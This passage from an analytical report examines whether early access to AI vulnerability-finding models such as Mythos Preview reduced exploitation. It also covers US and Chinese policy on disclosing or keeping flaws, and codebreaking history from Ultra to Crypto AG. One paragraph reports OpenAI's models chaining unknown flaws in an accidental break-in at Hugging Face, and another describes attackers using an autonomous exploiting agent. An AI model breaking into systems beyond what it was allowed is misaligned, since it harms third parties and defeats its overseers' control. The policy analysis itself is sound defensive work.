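It is fairly certain that disclosures rose, but the size of the increase depends on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40% and of borderline statistical significance. That comparison has to stop in May because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in June without naming them. For example, Oracle, which was not a launch partner, published about 28 flaws a month before the launch and 719 a month from June to September, but outsiders can't tell whether it used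 Mythos Preview.

The 13 firms could also buy Anthropic's public models, and the Chinese firms could not. After Mosk allows for a separate effect starting in February, when Opus 4.6 came out, the part attributed to Mythos Preview falls to about 63%. That may be too low, because the launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March, so the February effect includes some of its results.

### Where outside researchers went

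Large vendors run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers who report flaws. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, but some were now competing with security teams that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024.

After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it. Such a researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other vendors outside China. Researchers were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they seem to have switched to other code rather than stopped looking for flaws.

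The change is small in absolute terms, about one fewer flaw in the 13 firms' code every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done more than half their work there. Some of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. The number of outside reports to the 13 firms still roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024.

If experienced researchers moved to code that the model had not reached, early access may have helped vendors outside the program. Mosk counts the researchers' reports but not their income, so they may still have earned less.

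### Fewer attacks, or only more flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to the Chinese firms, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. A share can fall because attackers exploit fewer flaws or because the total number of flaws grows, so this drop alone is not strong evidence of protection.

The study's figures show how much the total matters. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The totals below are sums of the study's averages for each firm.

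| 13 firms, per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 343 | 675 |
| Exploited within three months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Share exploited | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The share nearly halves even though attackers use just as many flaws as before. The one-month share could have fallen for the same reason. If attacks stayed constant, disclosures would have to rise almost threefold for the share to drop from 1.4% to 0.5%. Over the full six months, the average number of disclosures across the 13 firms rose about fourfold. Mosk also attributes the lower share to the rise in disclosures and calls the fall "suggestive rather than established".

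Whether the fall is statistically significant also depends on the comparison group and the time period. It is significant relative to the Chinese firms after one month but not after three, and relative to the 26 other large firms after three months but not after one. Real protection could produce this pattern, but so could chance variation in a small number of cases.

The study found no change in the number of exploited flaws, but its estimate is too imprecise to show that early access failed. The margin of error runs from about 68% fewer exploited flaws to 38% more, and the data cover only two months of publications after the launch. Early access could have halved the number of exploited flaws without the study detecting it.

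Zero-days are the most relevant cases, since no user can install a fix before the attack. The share of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers were already using at publication fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the other large firms. But vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, and usually nobody has noticed attackers using the flaws that a model finds by reading code. A search that adds hundreds of these flaws therefore lowers the share almost automatically.

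If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should also fall, but it did not change detectably. It may be too early to see a fall, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. A fall would also be hard to detect because the 13 firms together have only about four zero-days a month. Even if nothing had changed, a two-month period would have four or fewer, instead of the expected eight, about one time in ten.

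The study gives better evidence that the extra disclosures did little immediate harm. The additional flaws scored as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting attacks, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Attackers therefore had more flaws and more exploit code available, but the number of flaws they exploited within three months did not double. Perhaps they have limited time and pick only the most useful flaws. If so, better AI tools could remove that limit and make the same disclosures more dangerous.

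### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic did not choose the 13 firms at random. They are rich and have strong security teams, so a hospital or a small software company might gain much less from the same model.

The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. Five of them account for about two thirds of the group's flaws, and the two largest, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. Attacks on Chinese products also come to light slowly, at a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the 13 firms with access. In the main study period, Mosk found only eight flaws in the Chinese firms' products that attackers had exploited within three months, against 59 for the firms with access, so a few late discoveries could change the comparison noticeably.

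China also has its own rules on reporting flaws. If the authorities had started holding back more flaws in April 2026, the effect of Mythos Preview would look larger than it was. Public records show no sign of this. Chinese vendors issued about 62 CVE records a month for their own products after the launch, up from 46. But flaws that never reached any public database wouldn't appear in these records.

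Finally, the study can't observe whether users installed the fixes.

### Other records of attacks

VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 fit the view that disclosures have grown much faster than attacks. According to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. CVE records grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number of flaws known to have been exploited grew by 10%.

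VulnCheck also identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI assistance. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that none of the major AI search programs had been running for the whole period.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) includes July and August and is less reassuring. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month between January and August 2026, up from 10.5 a month the year before. Of these, zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, with 22 in August alone. By subtraction, flaws first exploited after disclosure rose from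 about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published exploit code.

These figures cover all vendors, so they don't contradict the finding for the 13 firms. They show that zero-day attacks across the industry have not fallen despite early access, though the number might have risen further without it.

Google also found that 50% of the flaws it attributed to AI would let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Markovic (2026) explains in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that researchers tend to point AI agents at important systems, where flaws do more damage, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean AI is better at finding dangerous flaws. The sample is also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI and cloud companies often repair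 their own services without requesting a CVE.

One of these flaws shows how a defensive discovery can help attackers. An AI agent from Hacktron found it in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. For customers who were slow to update, the discovery may have led to an attack that would otherwise have come later or never.

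### Attackers' own use of AI

Fixing flaws early is worth more if attackers are already finding them with AI. In the clearest case, made public in May 2026, Google said that a criminal group had planned a wide-scale attack using a zero-day exploit, and that Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that the target was a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The exploit let someone with a stolen password get past the second login step.

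The evidence for AI involvement is indirect because it came from the structure of the code. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, called it "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene", according to Quartz (2026). The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, so a defender searching only for memory errors would probably not have found it first.

State-backed groups are using AI too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of prompts to analyse flaws and check exploits, and that a group with alleged links to China tried to get Google's Gemini model to look for flaws in router software. Neither example shows that the group found a new flaw this way.

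*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November, Google and its security firm Mandiant had found attackers using a system that exploited flaws without human input. Those flaws already had patches, so this case is better evidence of the danger of updating slowly than of the discovery of zero-days.

The best proof that AI can find and use zero-days against a real company comes from July's accidental break-in at Hugging Face. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No criminal group is publicly known to have used AI to do the same without human help. But investigators see only what attackers leave behind, and a well-made exploit may contain no trace of the model that helped write it. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking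 is already here, Google warns* (2026) that for every zero-day traceable to AI, there are "probably many more". That is plausible, but nobody has a reliable way to count them.

### Evidence that would settle the question

**A lottery for access** would give the most convincing answer. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could draw lots to decide who gets the model first, then count the exploited flaws in each group's products. Reliably detecting a halving would require about 47 exploited flaws in the group still waiting. At the 13 firms' rate of 6.5 a month, that would take a little over seven months of publications, plus three months to see whether the last ones are exploited. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about seven months after Mythos Preview, so the result would arrive too late to be used during the lead it measured, but it could guide the next program.

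**Old attack records** could give an answer sooner. Once a flaw is public, vendors and security companies can search their stored logs for signs that someone used it earlier. If an AI-found flaw turns up in those logs, an attacker had been using it and has now lost it. Google Threat Intelligence Group already revises its zero-day counts when it learns of past incidents, so the counts for 2026 will probably rise.

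**A test on zero-days that attackers have used** would show whether defenders are finding the kinds of flaws attackers exploit. Researchers could give the model the code as it was before each fix and count how many of the flaws it finds. They would need to use attacks that came to light after the model's training, since its training data might otherwise include descriptions of the flaws. If the model found most of them, an earlier search could plausibly have stopped those attacks. If it found few, even thousands of fixes to other flaws would be weak evidence that early access had protected anyone.

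**Installation records** are needed to work out how many people were protected when attackers lost the use of a flaw. Many vendors can see how many machines have each update. If they published the share of machines that had the fix on the day of the first known attack, outsiders could estimate how many users it had reached in time.

**Fixes to secretly held flaws** would be the most direct measure. An intelligence agency knows which zero-days it has and can see when a vendor fixes one. If the number fixed each month rose sharply after April 2026, especially in the 13 firms' products, early access was probably removing flaws that capable attackers wanted. An agency is unlikely to publish that number but could report it to the officials who oversee the agency.

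## Deciding whether a government should disclose a flaw or keep it

An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day can tell the vendor and lose a way into its targets' computers, or it can keep the flaw and leave its own country's computers exposed as well. The United States has a written procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" is government jargon for the interests each agency has in a decision.

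The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014. That year, Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and revealed the VEP to support its denial. But Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that agencies had not followed the process between 2010 and 2013. Only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and it did so internally.

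### Who decides, and on what grounds

The White House published a new charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked its release to concern over classified hacking tools that the government had lost and others had used in large attacks.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board. The CIA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and US Cyber Command, break into foreign systems. Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy mostly have systems and industries to protect. The State and Justice departments, ODNI and the White House budget office fill the other seats. A decision goes through these steps:

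1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description and a recommendation to the secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the finder has seven business days to tell the vendor. If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again within a year, or at once if it learns that someone else is exploiting it.

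The board also has options in between, such as limiting how agencies may use a flaw or warning only selected organisations.

Under the charter, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much damage they could do with it. It also weighs the flaw's value to spies and police, and the harm to relations with companies and allies if the secret came out. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", in a post quoted by the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

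These judgments are hard to make well. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to work out where its code is used, because other companies build it into medical devices and banking machines. A government board knows less than Microsoft about where that code is used.

Some flaws never reach the board. Rapid7's *Welcome transparency on government's process for disclosing vulnerabilities* (2017) criticises broad exceptions for flaws that come from partners, including foreign governments and commercial suppliers, and for those used in "sensitive operations", a term the charter doesn't define. Zero Day reports that a flaw bought under a non-disclosure agreement is exempt too, though the agency must still tell the board's chair about it. An agency that wants to avoid a vote therefore has a reason to buy flaws instead of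 finding them. The process is a policy, not a law, so a president can change it, but the administration must notify Congress's intelligence committees of any change.

### The few published totals

ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the first official count of flaws disclosed through the VEP. The government disclosed 39 in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new and 10 were flaws the board had decided to keep in earlier years. ODNI doesn't know how many of the 39 now have a patch, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

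Officials had previously said that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of that year's new submissions, the board kept about three. The government also disclosed ten older flaws that year, so it was holding at least ten when the year began. This is consistent with Jason Healey's estimate that the NSA held dozens.

The 90% figure is weak evidence that the process favors defense. It leaves out exempt flaws, and it counts a minor flaw in an obscure program the same as one that gives access to every Windows computer. The board could disclose 90% of the flaws it reviews and still keep all the valuable ones. The office of Senator Ron Wyden, which published the count, also wants to know how often the agencies that attack systems outvote those that defend them.

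### Nobody but us

Keeping a flaw is easiest to defend when no rival could use it. American officials call this judgment NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". In 2013, former NSA director Michael Hayden gave The Washington Post the example of an encryption weakness that takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" to exploit. He argued that if nobody else had such computers, the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness fixed.

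In *Nobody But Us*, a 2017 paper for the Hoover Institution, Ben Buchanan argued that this approach had let the United States spy on others without weakening its own security much, but was failing as rivals caught up. The judgment that no one else can use a flaw holds only if rivals lack the people, computers or access needed to find and exploit it. The holder must also be able to use the flaw without revealing it to the target, and keep anyone from stealing it.

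A lead in AI can restore the first condition for a while. When OpenAI searched Linux in October 2026, GPT-6 Cyber gave it an advantage much like that of Hayden's four acres of computers, because few organisations, if any, had a comparable model. But while a rival had to build or buy its own supercomputers, it can download open-weight models, which have recently caught up with the leading models within four to seven months. An agency that keeps a flaw because only the best AI model can find it should set a date for that judgment to expire.

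### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 give the best-known estimates of rediscovery, and they disagree by a factor of about three.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND studied about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had built or acquired between 2002 and 2016. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years after first discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile.

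In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL to count how often more than one party had reported the same flaw. They estimated that people rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

Part of the gap comes from which software was searched and who searched it. Browser makers and Google pay large numbers of people to search the same code, often with the same testing tools, so several of them find the same easy flaws. Experts chose RAND's flaws because they could build working exploits for them, so these flaws are probably closer to what an intelligence agency would keep.

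The two studies also counted different things. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public. If a Russian agency had found one of the flaws and secretly used it, they would have counted the flaw as still exclusive. Their 5.7% figure is therefore too low for a government whose main worry is other governments. The estimate in *Taking Stock* may also be low, because people stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has fixed it.

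For a rough idea of what these rates mean for a government, assume that the rate stays the same each year:

flaws still exclusive = flaws kept × (1 − yearly rediscovery rate)^years

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Exclusive after 1 year, of 100 kept | Exclusive after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 94 | 84 |
| 15% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, low) | 85 | 61 |
| 20% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, high) | 80 | 51 |
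| 50% (an assumption: a rival runs an equally strong model over the same code) | 50 | 13 |

Even the lowest rediscovery rate is a problem for an agency that holds many flaws. If it holds 50, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them will be rediscovered within a year.

Nobody has published a measured rate for the last row, but some evidence suggests it would be high. Stenberg lists duplicate reports among curl's problems and notes that more than one person runs the same AI tools, and three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. Still, the rate could be 30% or 80%. At 80%, 20 of the 100 flaws would still be exclusive after one year, and about one after three years.

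The losses would also come in bursts. A rival's first search would find most of the flaws that its model can find, and the rest might stay secret until it got a better model. Suppose rediscovery runs at 15% a year until a rival gets an equal model on day 165, the middle of AISI's range for the open-weight lag. About 93 of the 100 flaws are still exclusive then. If the rival finds half of them in a ten-day search, about 46 are left. The board's yearly review would still be more than six months away.

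The agency wouldn't know which 46 flaws were still unknown to others. To learn more, it could run the best open-weight model over the same software and disclose any kept flaw that the model finds. A miss would be weaker evidence than a hit, because a rival with better tools or more patience might still find the flaw, but the test would cost little compared with the damage from a wrong NOBUS judgment. The agency could repeat it whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out, without waiting for the yearly review.

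### EternalBlue

A government can also lose a flaw to theft, as happened with EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and one called the resulting intelligence "unreal". They also said staff had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

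| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2012, or earlier | The NSA starts using EternalBlue |
| Early 2017 | The NSA, having learned of the theft, warns Microsoft |
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| April 14, 2017 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes the exploit |
| May 12, 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world |
| June 27, 2017 | NotPetya starts in Ukraine and spreads abroad |

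WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital and other health service trusts. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. They blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies far from its Ukrainian targets, including the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated NotPetya's total damage at about $10 billion.

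Keeping the flaw secret did not cause all of this damage. The patch came out 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, and victims could have installed it. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so it reached some computers that had the patch. Still, if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, users would have had about five years to update instead of two months, and the Shadow Brokers would have had a much less useful exploit to publish. In return for the secrecy, the NSA got five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders can't check.

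Rediscovery usually removes flaws from a government's store a few at a time, while a thief can take them all at once. If the chance of theft is 5% a year, the average yearly loss is close to what RAND's rediscovery rate implies, but the government loses nothing to theft in most years and the whole store in the year a theft happens. It can limit that loss by keeping fewer flaws and by preparing a warning and a draft patch for each vendor in advance. Having these ready would have saved Microsoft some time in early 2017.

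A government can also reveal an exploit by using it. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published their copies. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools from traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. Each use of an exploit is probably riskier now than it was then, because AI can help reconstruct it.

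### A flood of flaws and a slow committee

*After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires the United States to move beyond the VEP. The argument deserves attention because Michael Daniel, who wrote the article with Healey, was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser and used to help run the process.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 flaws made public in 2026 by November 13, more than double the total for all of 2025. The VEP disclosed 39 in the only year for which it has published figures. If the NSA ran a search like OpenAI's and found 948 exploitable flaws in Linux, the agencies would have five business days to respond. If each of the board's ten members spent one hour on each flaw, the review would take 9,480 hours, or roughly four and a half years of full-time work for one person.

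A replacement could send every flaw to the vendor automatically unless an agency asked to keep it, and the board would review only those requests. If the NSA asked to keep 20 of the 948 flaws, reviewing them at the same hour per member for each flaw would take 200 hours in total. Each permission to keep a flaw could end after, say, 90 days unless the board renewed it, so that a flaw wouldn't stay secret just because nobody had time to discuss it.

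The government would also have to do more than send maintainers a report of each flaw. They already have thousands of unresolved reports from AI companies, and another 928 from the NSA would add to the backlog. The government could supply tested patches or pay for maintainers' time, and it could start counting how many of its disclosures lead to a fix.

### If flaws are plentiful, does one disclosure matter?

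The case for keeping some flaws also starts from how many there are. If a program contains thousands of usable flaws, fixing one barely hinders an attacker, who can use another. Disclosure also has drawbacks. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, and that outages in November at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and other organisations suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. On this view, a government can disclose most of the flaws it finds, keep a useful number, and leave the public no worse off.

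The security specialist Dan Geer put the underlying question in a 2014 speech: are flaws sparse or dense? If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces what attackers have. If they are dense, one more fix makes almost no difference. The formula for repeated searches, rearranged for a government and a rival that each find flaws at random in the same program, makes the choice clearer. On average,

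flaws both know = (flaws the government knows × flaws the rival knows) ÷ total flaws

Suppose a government and its rival each know 50 flaws in a program. If the program has 1,000 flaws, they share two or three, so the government would take away only 5% of the rival's flaws by disclosing all of its own. If the program has 100 flaws, they share 25, and disclosure would take away half.

But searches aren't random. Two similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, so the overlap can be large even when the total is huge. This is the weak point in the case for keeping flaws, which depends on rivals finding different flaws as well as on flaws being plentiful. The duplicates at curl and PHP suggest that rivals often find the same ones. However, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox months after Mythos Preview had searched it, which is evidence of less overlap. The overlap probably varies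 a lot from program to program, and an agency could measure it with repeated searches before deciding what to keep.

Abundance also means the government loses less by disclosing a flaw. If it can find another Linux flaw for about $1,279, it gives up little by reporting the first. Reliable ways into well-protected targets, such as a particular phone, remain scarce. Pesoli and colleagues argue that exploit chains that provide such access remain expensive even when candidate reports are cheap, and cite offers in 2024 of up to $5 million for Android exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome. So the argument from abundance justifies keeping at most a few flaws that form part of such a chain, not hundreds of ordinary ones.

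### China's two-day rule

China instead gets early knowledge of flaws through a reporting rule. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report any flaw in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rule also bars people from giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

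China enforces this reporting rule. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba engineer had found a critical flaw in Log4j, a tool built into many Java programs, and the company had told the tool's American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares the flaw reports it receives with other bodies, including one under the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain why Chinese state groups were using more zero-days.

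The American and Chinese systems supply different kinds of flaws. The US government keeps few flaws through the VEP, but some last for years because the vendor doesn't know about them. The Chinese reporting rule supplies many more, but they are short-lived because the vendor already knows about them and is probably writing a fix. In the invented image-library case, the vendor received the report on March 11 and released the fix on May 29. If the vendor were Chinese, the ministry would have the details by March 13, 77 days before any user could install the fix. Nearly all of that time is useful for attacks if a model can write an exploit in hours, whereas much of it was of little use when writing one took weeks.

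Anyone who reports a flaw to a Chinese vendor should expect the Chinese government to learn of it within days. This matters most when the flaw is in code that Western products also use. The finder could tell the maintainers of that code first and give the vendor the details once a fix is ready, but the vendor's customers would then be protected later.

### Does the VEP cover flaws that a private model finds?

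The charter applies when the US government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw that isn't public. Whether it covers a flaw found by a company's AI therefore depends on whether and how the government learns of it.

| How the flaw comes to light | Does the VEP apply? |
|---|---|
| A company finds it and tells only the vendor | No |
| A government agency finds it with the company's model | Yes, unless an exception applies |
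| A company shares it with the government before a fix exists | Unclear |
| An agency buys it under a non-disclosure agreement | No, though the agency must tell the board's chair |

The first row now covers far more flaws than the VEP is known to have reviewed, including the thousands in Anthropic's queue. The second row is no longer hypothetical. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that tests with Mythos had found flaws in those systems. If one of these flaws is in a commercial product that the government also uses, the board should decide what to do about it. If it is in software that only the government has, there is no outside vendor to tell.

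The third row is the most troublesome. SC Media named Anthropic as an expected participant in Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for AI-found flaws. When a company reports a flaw there, the vendor will usually hear about it too, so a vote on disclosure would be pointless. But an agency could still use the flaw until the vendor releases a fix, which may take months, and the exception for commercial partners might let it do so without a review. The government would then gain much the same advantage that China gets from its two-day rule, though American companies would be supplying the flaws voluntarily.

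A short written rule could settle this by barring agencies from using any flaw that reaches them through Gold Eagle until the vendor has released a fix and users have had 30 days to install it. The NSA would lose some short-lived ways into foreign systems, and it would need an exception for flaws it had already found itself, backed by dated records. In return, companies and foreign vendors would have less reason to withhold reports from the clearinghouse.

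## Keeping a lead secret: lessons from codebreaking

A government that keeps a software flaw secret is betting that no rival will find it and that its targets won't notice its use. Codebreakers have long made the same bet, and declassified records show how some of them fared. In two of the cases below, Ultra and differential cryptanalysis, one side had a method that the other thought impossible or had never considered. In the other two cases, Crypto AG and Dual EC DRBG, an intelligence agency got a weakness built into something that other people trusted, though for Dual EC DRBG this is only probable.

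### Ultra: reading Enigma

In the Second World War, Germany enciphered much of its military radio traffic with Enigma, an electromechanical machine whose settings changed every day. Ultra was the Allied code name for intelligence gained by breaking Enigma and other high-grade enemy ciphers.

Polish codebreakers built an early machine for attacking Enigma in the 1930s. Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, developed a version about fifteen times as powerful, according to *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, a talk by Hinsley (1993), a historian who had worked there. Britain's was the only government to put all its codebreakers in one place, and Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944. The codebreakers also needed the luck of careless German operators and captured cipher material. Hinsley thinks the Germans were nearly right to believe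 that Enigma was safe.

Every use of a decrypted message could reveal that the Allies were reading enemy communications. If Allied aircraft kept finding ships in open sea, the Germans would wonder how. Under the War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), commanders could not attack a specific target known from Ultra, the intelligence from decrypts, until a reconnaissance flight or some other cover could explain how they had found it. They could not pass on the exact time or place of an enemy operation to units that were not allowed to know about Ultra. Few officers saw the decrypts, and commanders were to avoid posting anyone who had seen them where the enemy might capture them.

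The cover stories convinced the Germans that the Allies had much better long-range detection equipment, according to USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a 1951 review for the board that oversaw American communications intelligence. When the Italians warned the Germans that the Allies might be reading their ciphers, the Germans dismissed the idea.

The clearest benefit came at sea. From June 1941, Bletchley read German naval Enigma with little delay, and the navy steered convoys away from U-boats, the German submarines. Sinkings fell from 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June to 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley's lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992) cites an estimate that Ultra, the intelligence from codebreaking, saved about 1.5 million tons in those months, or 350 ships.

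The German navy took this advantage away without knowing it existed. In early 1942 it gave its Atlantic U-boats a new Enigma key, which Bletchley could not read until December. When the U-boats returned to the convoy routes that autumn, after months off the American coast, sinkings rose sharply. Sinkings fell again once Bletchley broke the key, but by March 1943 there were so many U-boats at sea that convoys could not avoid them even with the decrypts. The Allies won that spring with stronger escorts, better radar and longer-range air cover, which the decrypts helped them use well.

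Historians disagree about how far Ultra shortened the war. Hinsley argued that without it the Normandy landings might have been delayed from 1944 to 1946, and once suggested that the war would have lasted two, three or possibly four more years. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records a more cautious estimate of certainly one year and perhaps two. Some historians think Ultra shortened the war by as little as three months, roughly the time between Germany's surrender and the first atomic bombs. These figures depend on guesses about what the Allies would have done without Ultra, so its effect on shipping in 1941 is much better established than any estimate for the whole war.

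The Allies kept the secret for almost thirty years after the war. Until F. W. Winterbotham's book *The Ultra Secret* came out in 1974, most historians explained Allied decisions without knowing about the decrypts behind them.

### The price of protecting a source

A secret source is useful only if someone acts on it, but each action risks losing it. A simple rule is to act only if

gain from acting > chance that acting exposes the source × value of what the source would still provide

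Hinsley cites an estimate that Ultra saved about 250,000 tons of shipping a month in late 1941. If it would otherwise have kept saving that much for another year, exposing it would have meant losing 3 million tons. A 1% chance of exposure would then have meant losing 30,000 tons on average, or about seven ships, so taking that risk to save one ship would have been a mistake. But if the Germans had been going to change their ciphers in a month anyway, the same risk would have meant an average loss of only 2,500 tons, less than one ship. The War Department assumed Ultra would last a long time and told commanders that a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to it.

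Too much secrecy can also keep people from using intelligence. In 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, but many of the officials who had to prepare for war never saw the results. The congressional inquiry into the attack on Pearl Harbor, which USCIB's review quotes, found that officials had valued the secret of the broken codes above the information in the messages. Early in the war, Britain disguised decrypts as reports from secret agents, and some recipients threw them away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels".

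An agency that keeps an unfixed software flaw secret faces the same difficulty in protecting its own country's hospitals. Many hospitals will ignore advice to disconnect a program if the agency gives no reason, but if it explains why, the secret may leak within a week.

### Crypto AG: selling the weakness

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell the best models only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company released an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Three years later the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. Miller (2020) reported the purchase in *The intelligence coup of the century*, drawing on a classified CIA history and a German one.

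The rigged machines seemed to produce an endless stream of random characters, but the stream repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to break it. Friendly governments got secure versions. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners' identities, and only one member of the company's board knew of the CIA's involvement.

The company's own engineers were harder to fool. In 1977 the chief executive fired one who had fixed the weakness in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Another engineer designed an algorithm so strong that the company sold the 50 machines containing it to banks, to keep them from foreign governments. The agencies then recruited a respected Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, to help design weaknesses that standard tests would miss and that would look like human error if anyone found them. When Argentina suspected its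 machines after the Falklands War of 1982, Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an older device, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

At times, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG's machines. During Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages from these machines and could read 80% to 90% of Iran's traffic. In many years, the company also made a profit, which the two agencies split. But the Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never bought from it, so the machines gave the United States information about its main rivals only through other countries' messages about them.

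The operation survived several scares. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described the contents of Libyan messages, which worried Iran because Libya used the same machines. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the CIA, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million. Bühler then told Swiss journalists about the affair, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately. The BND became afraid to continue and sold its share to the CIA in 1993. The CIA carried on until it sold the company's assets in 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the whole operation in February 2020.

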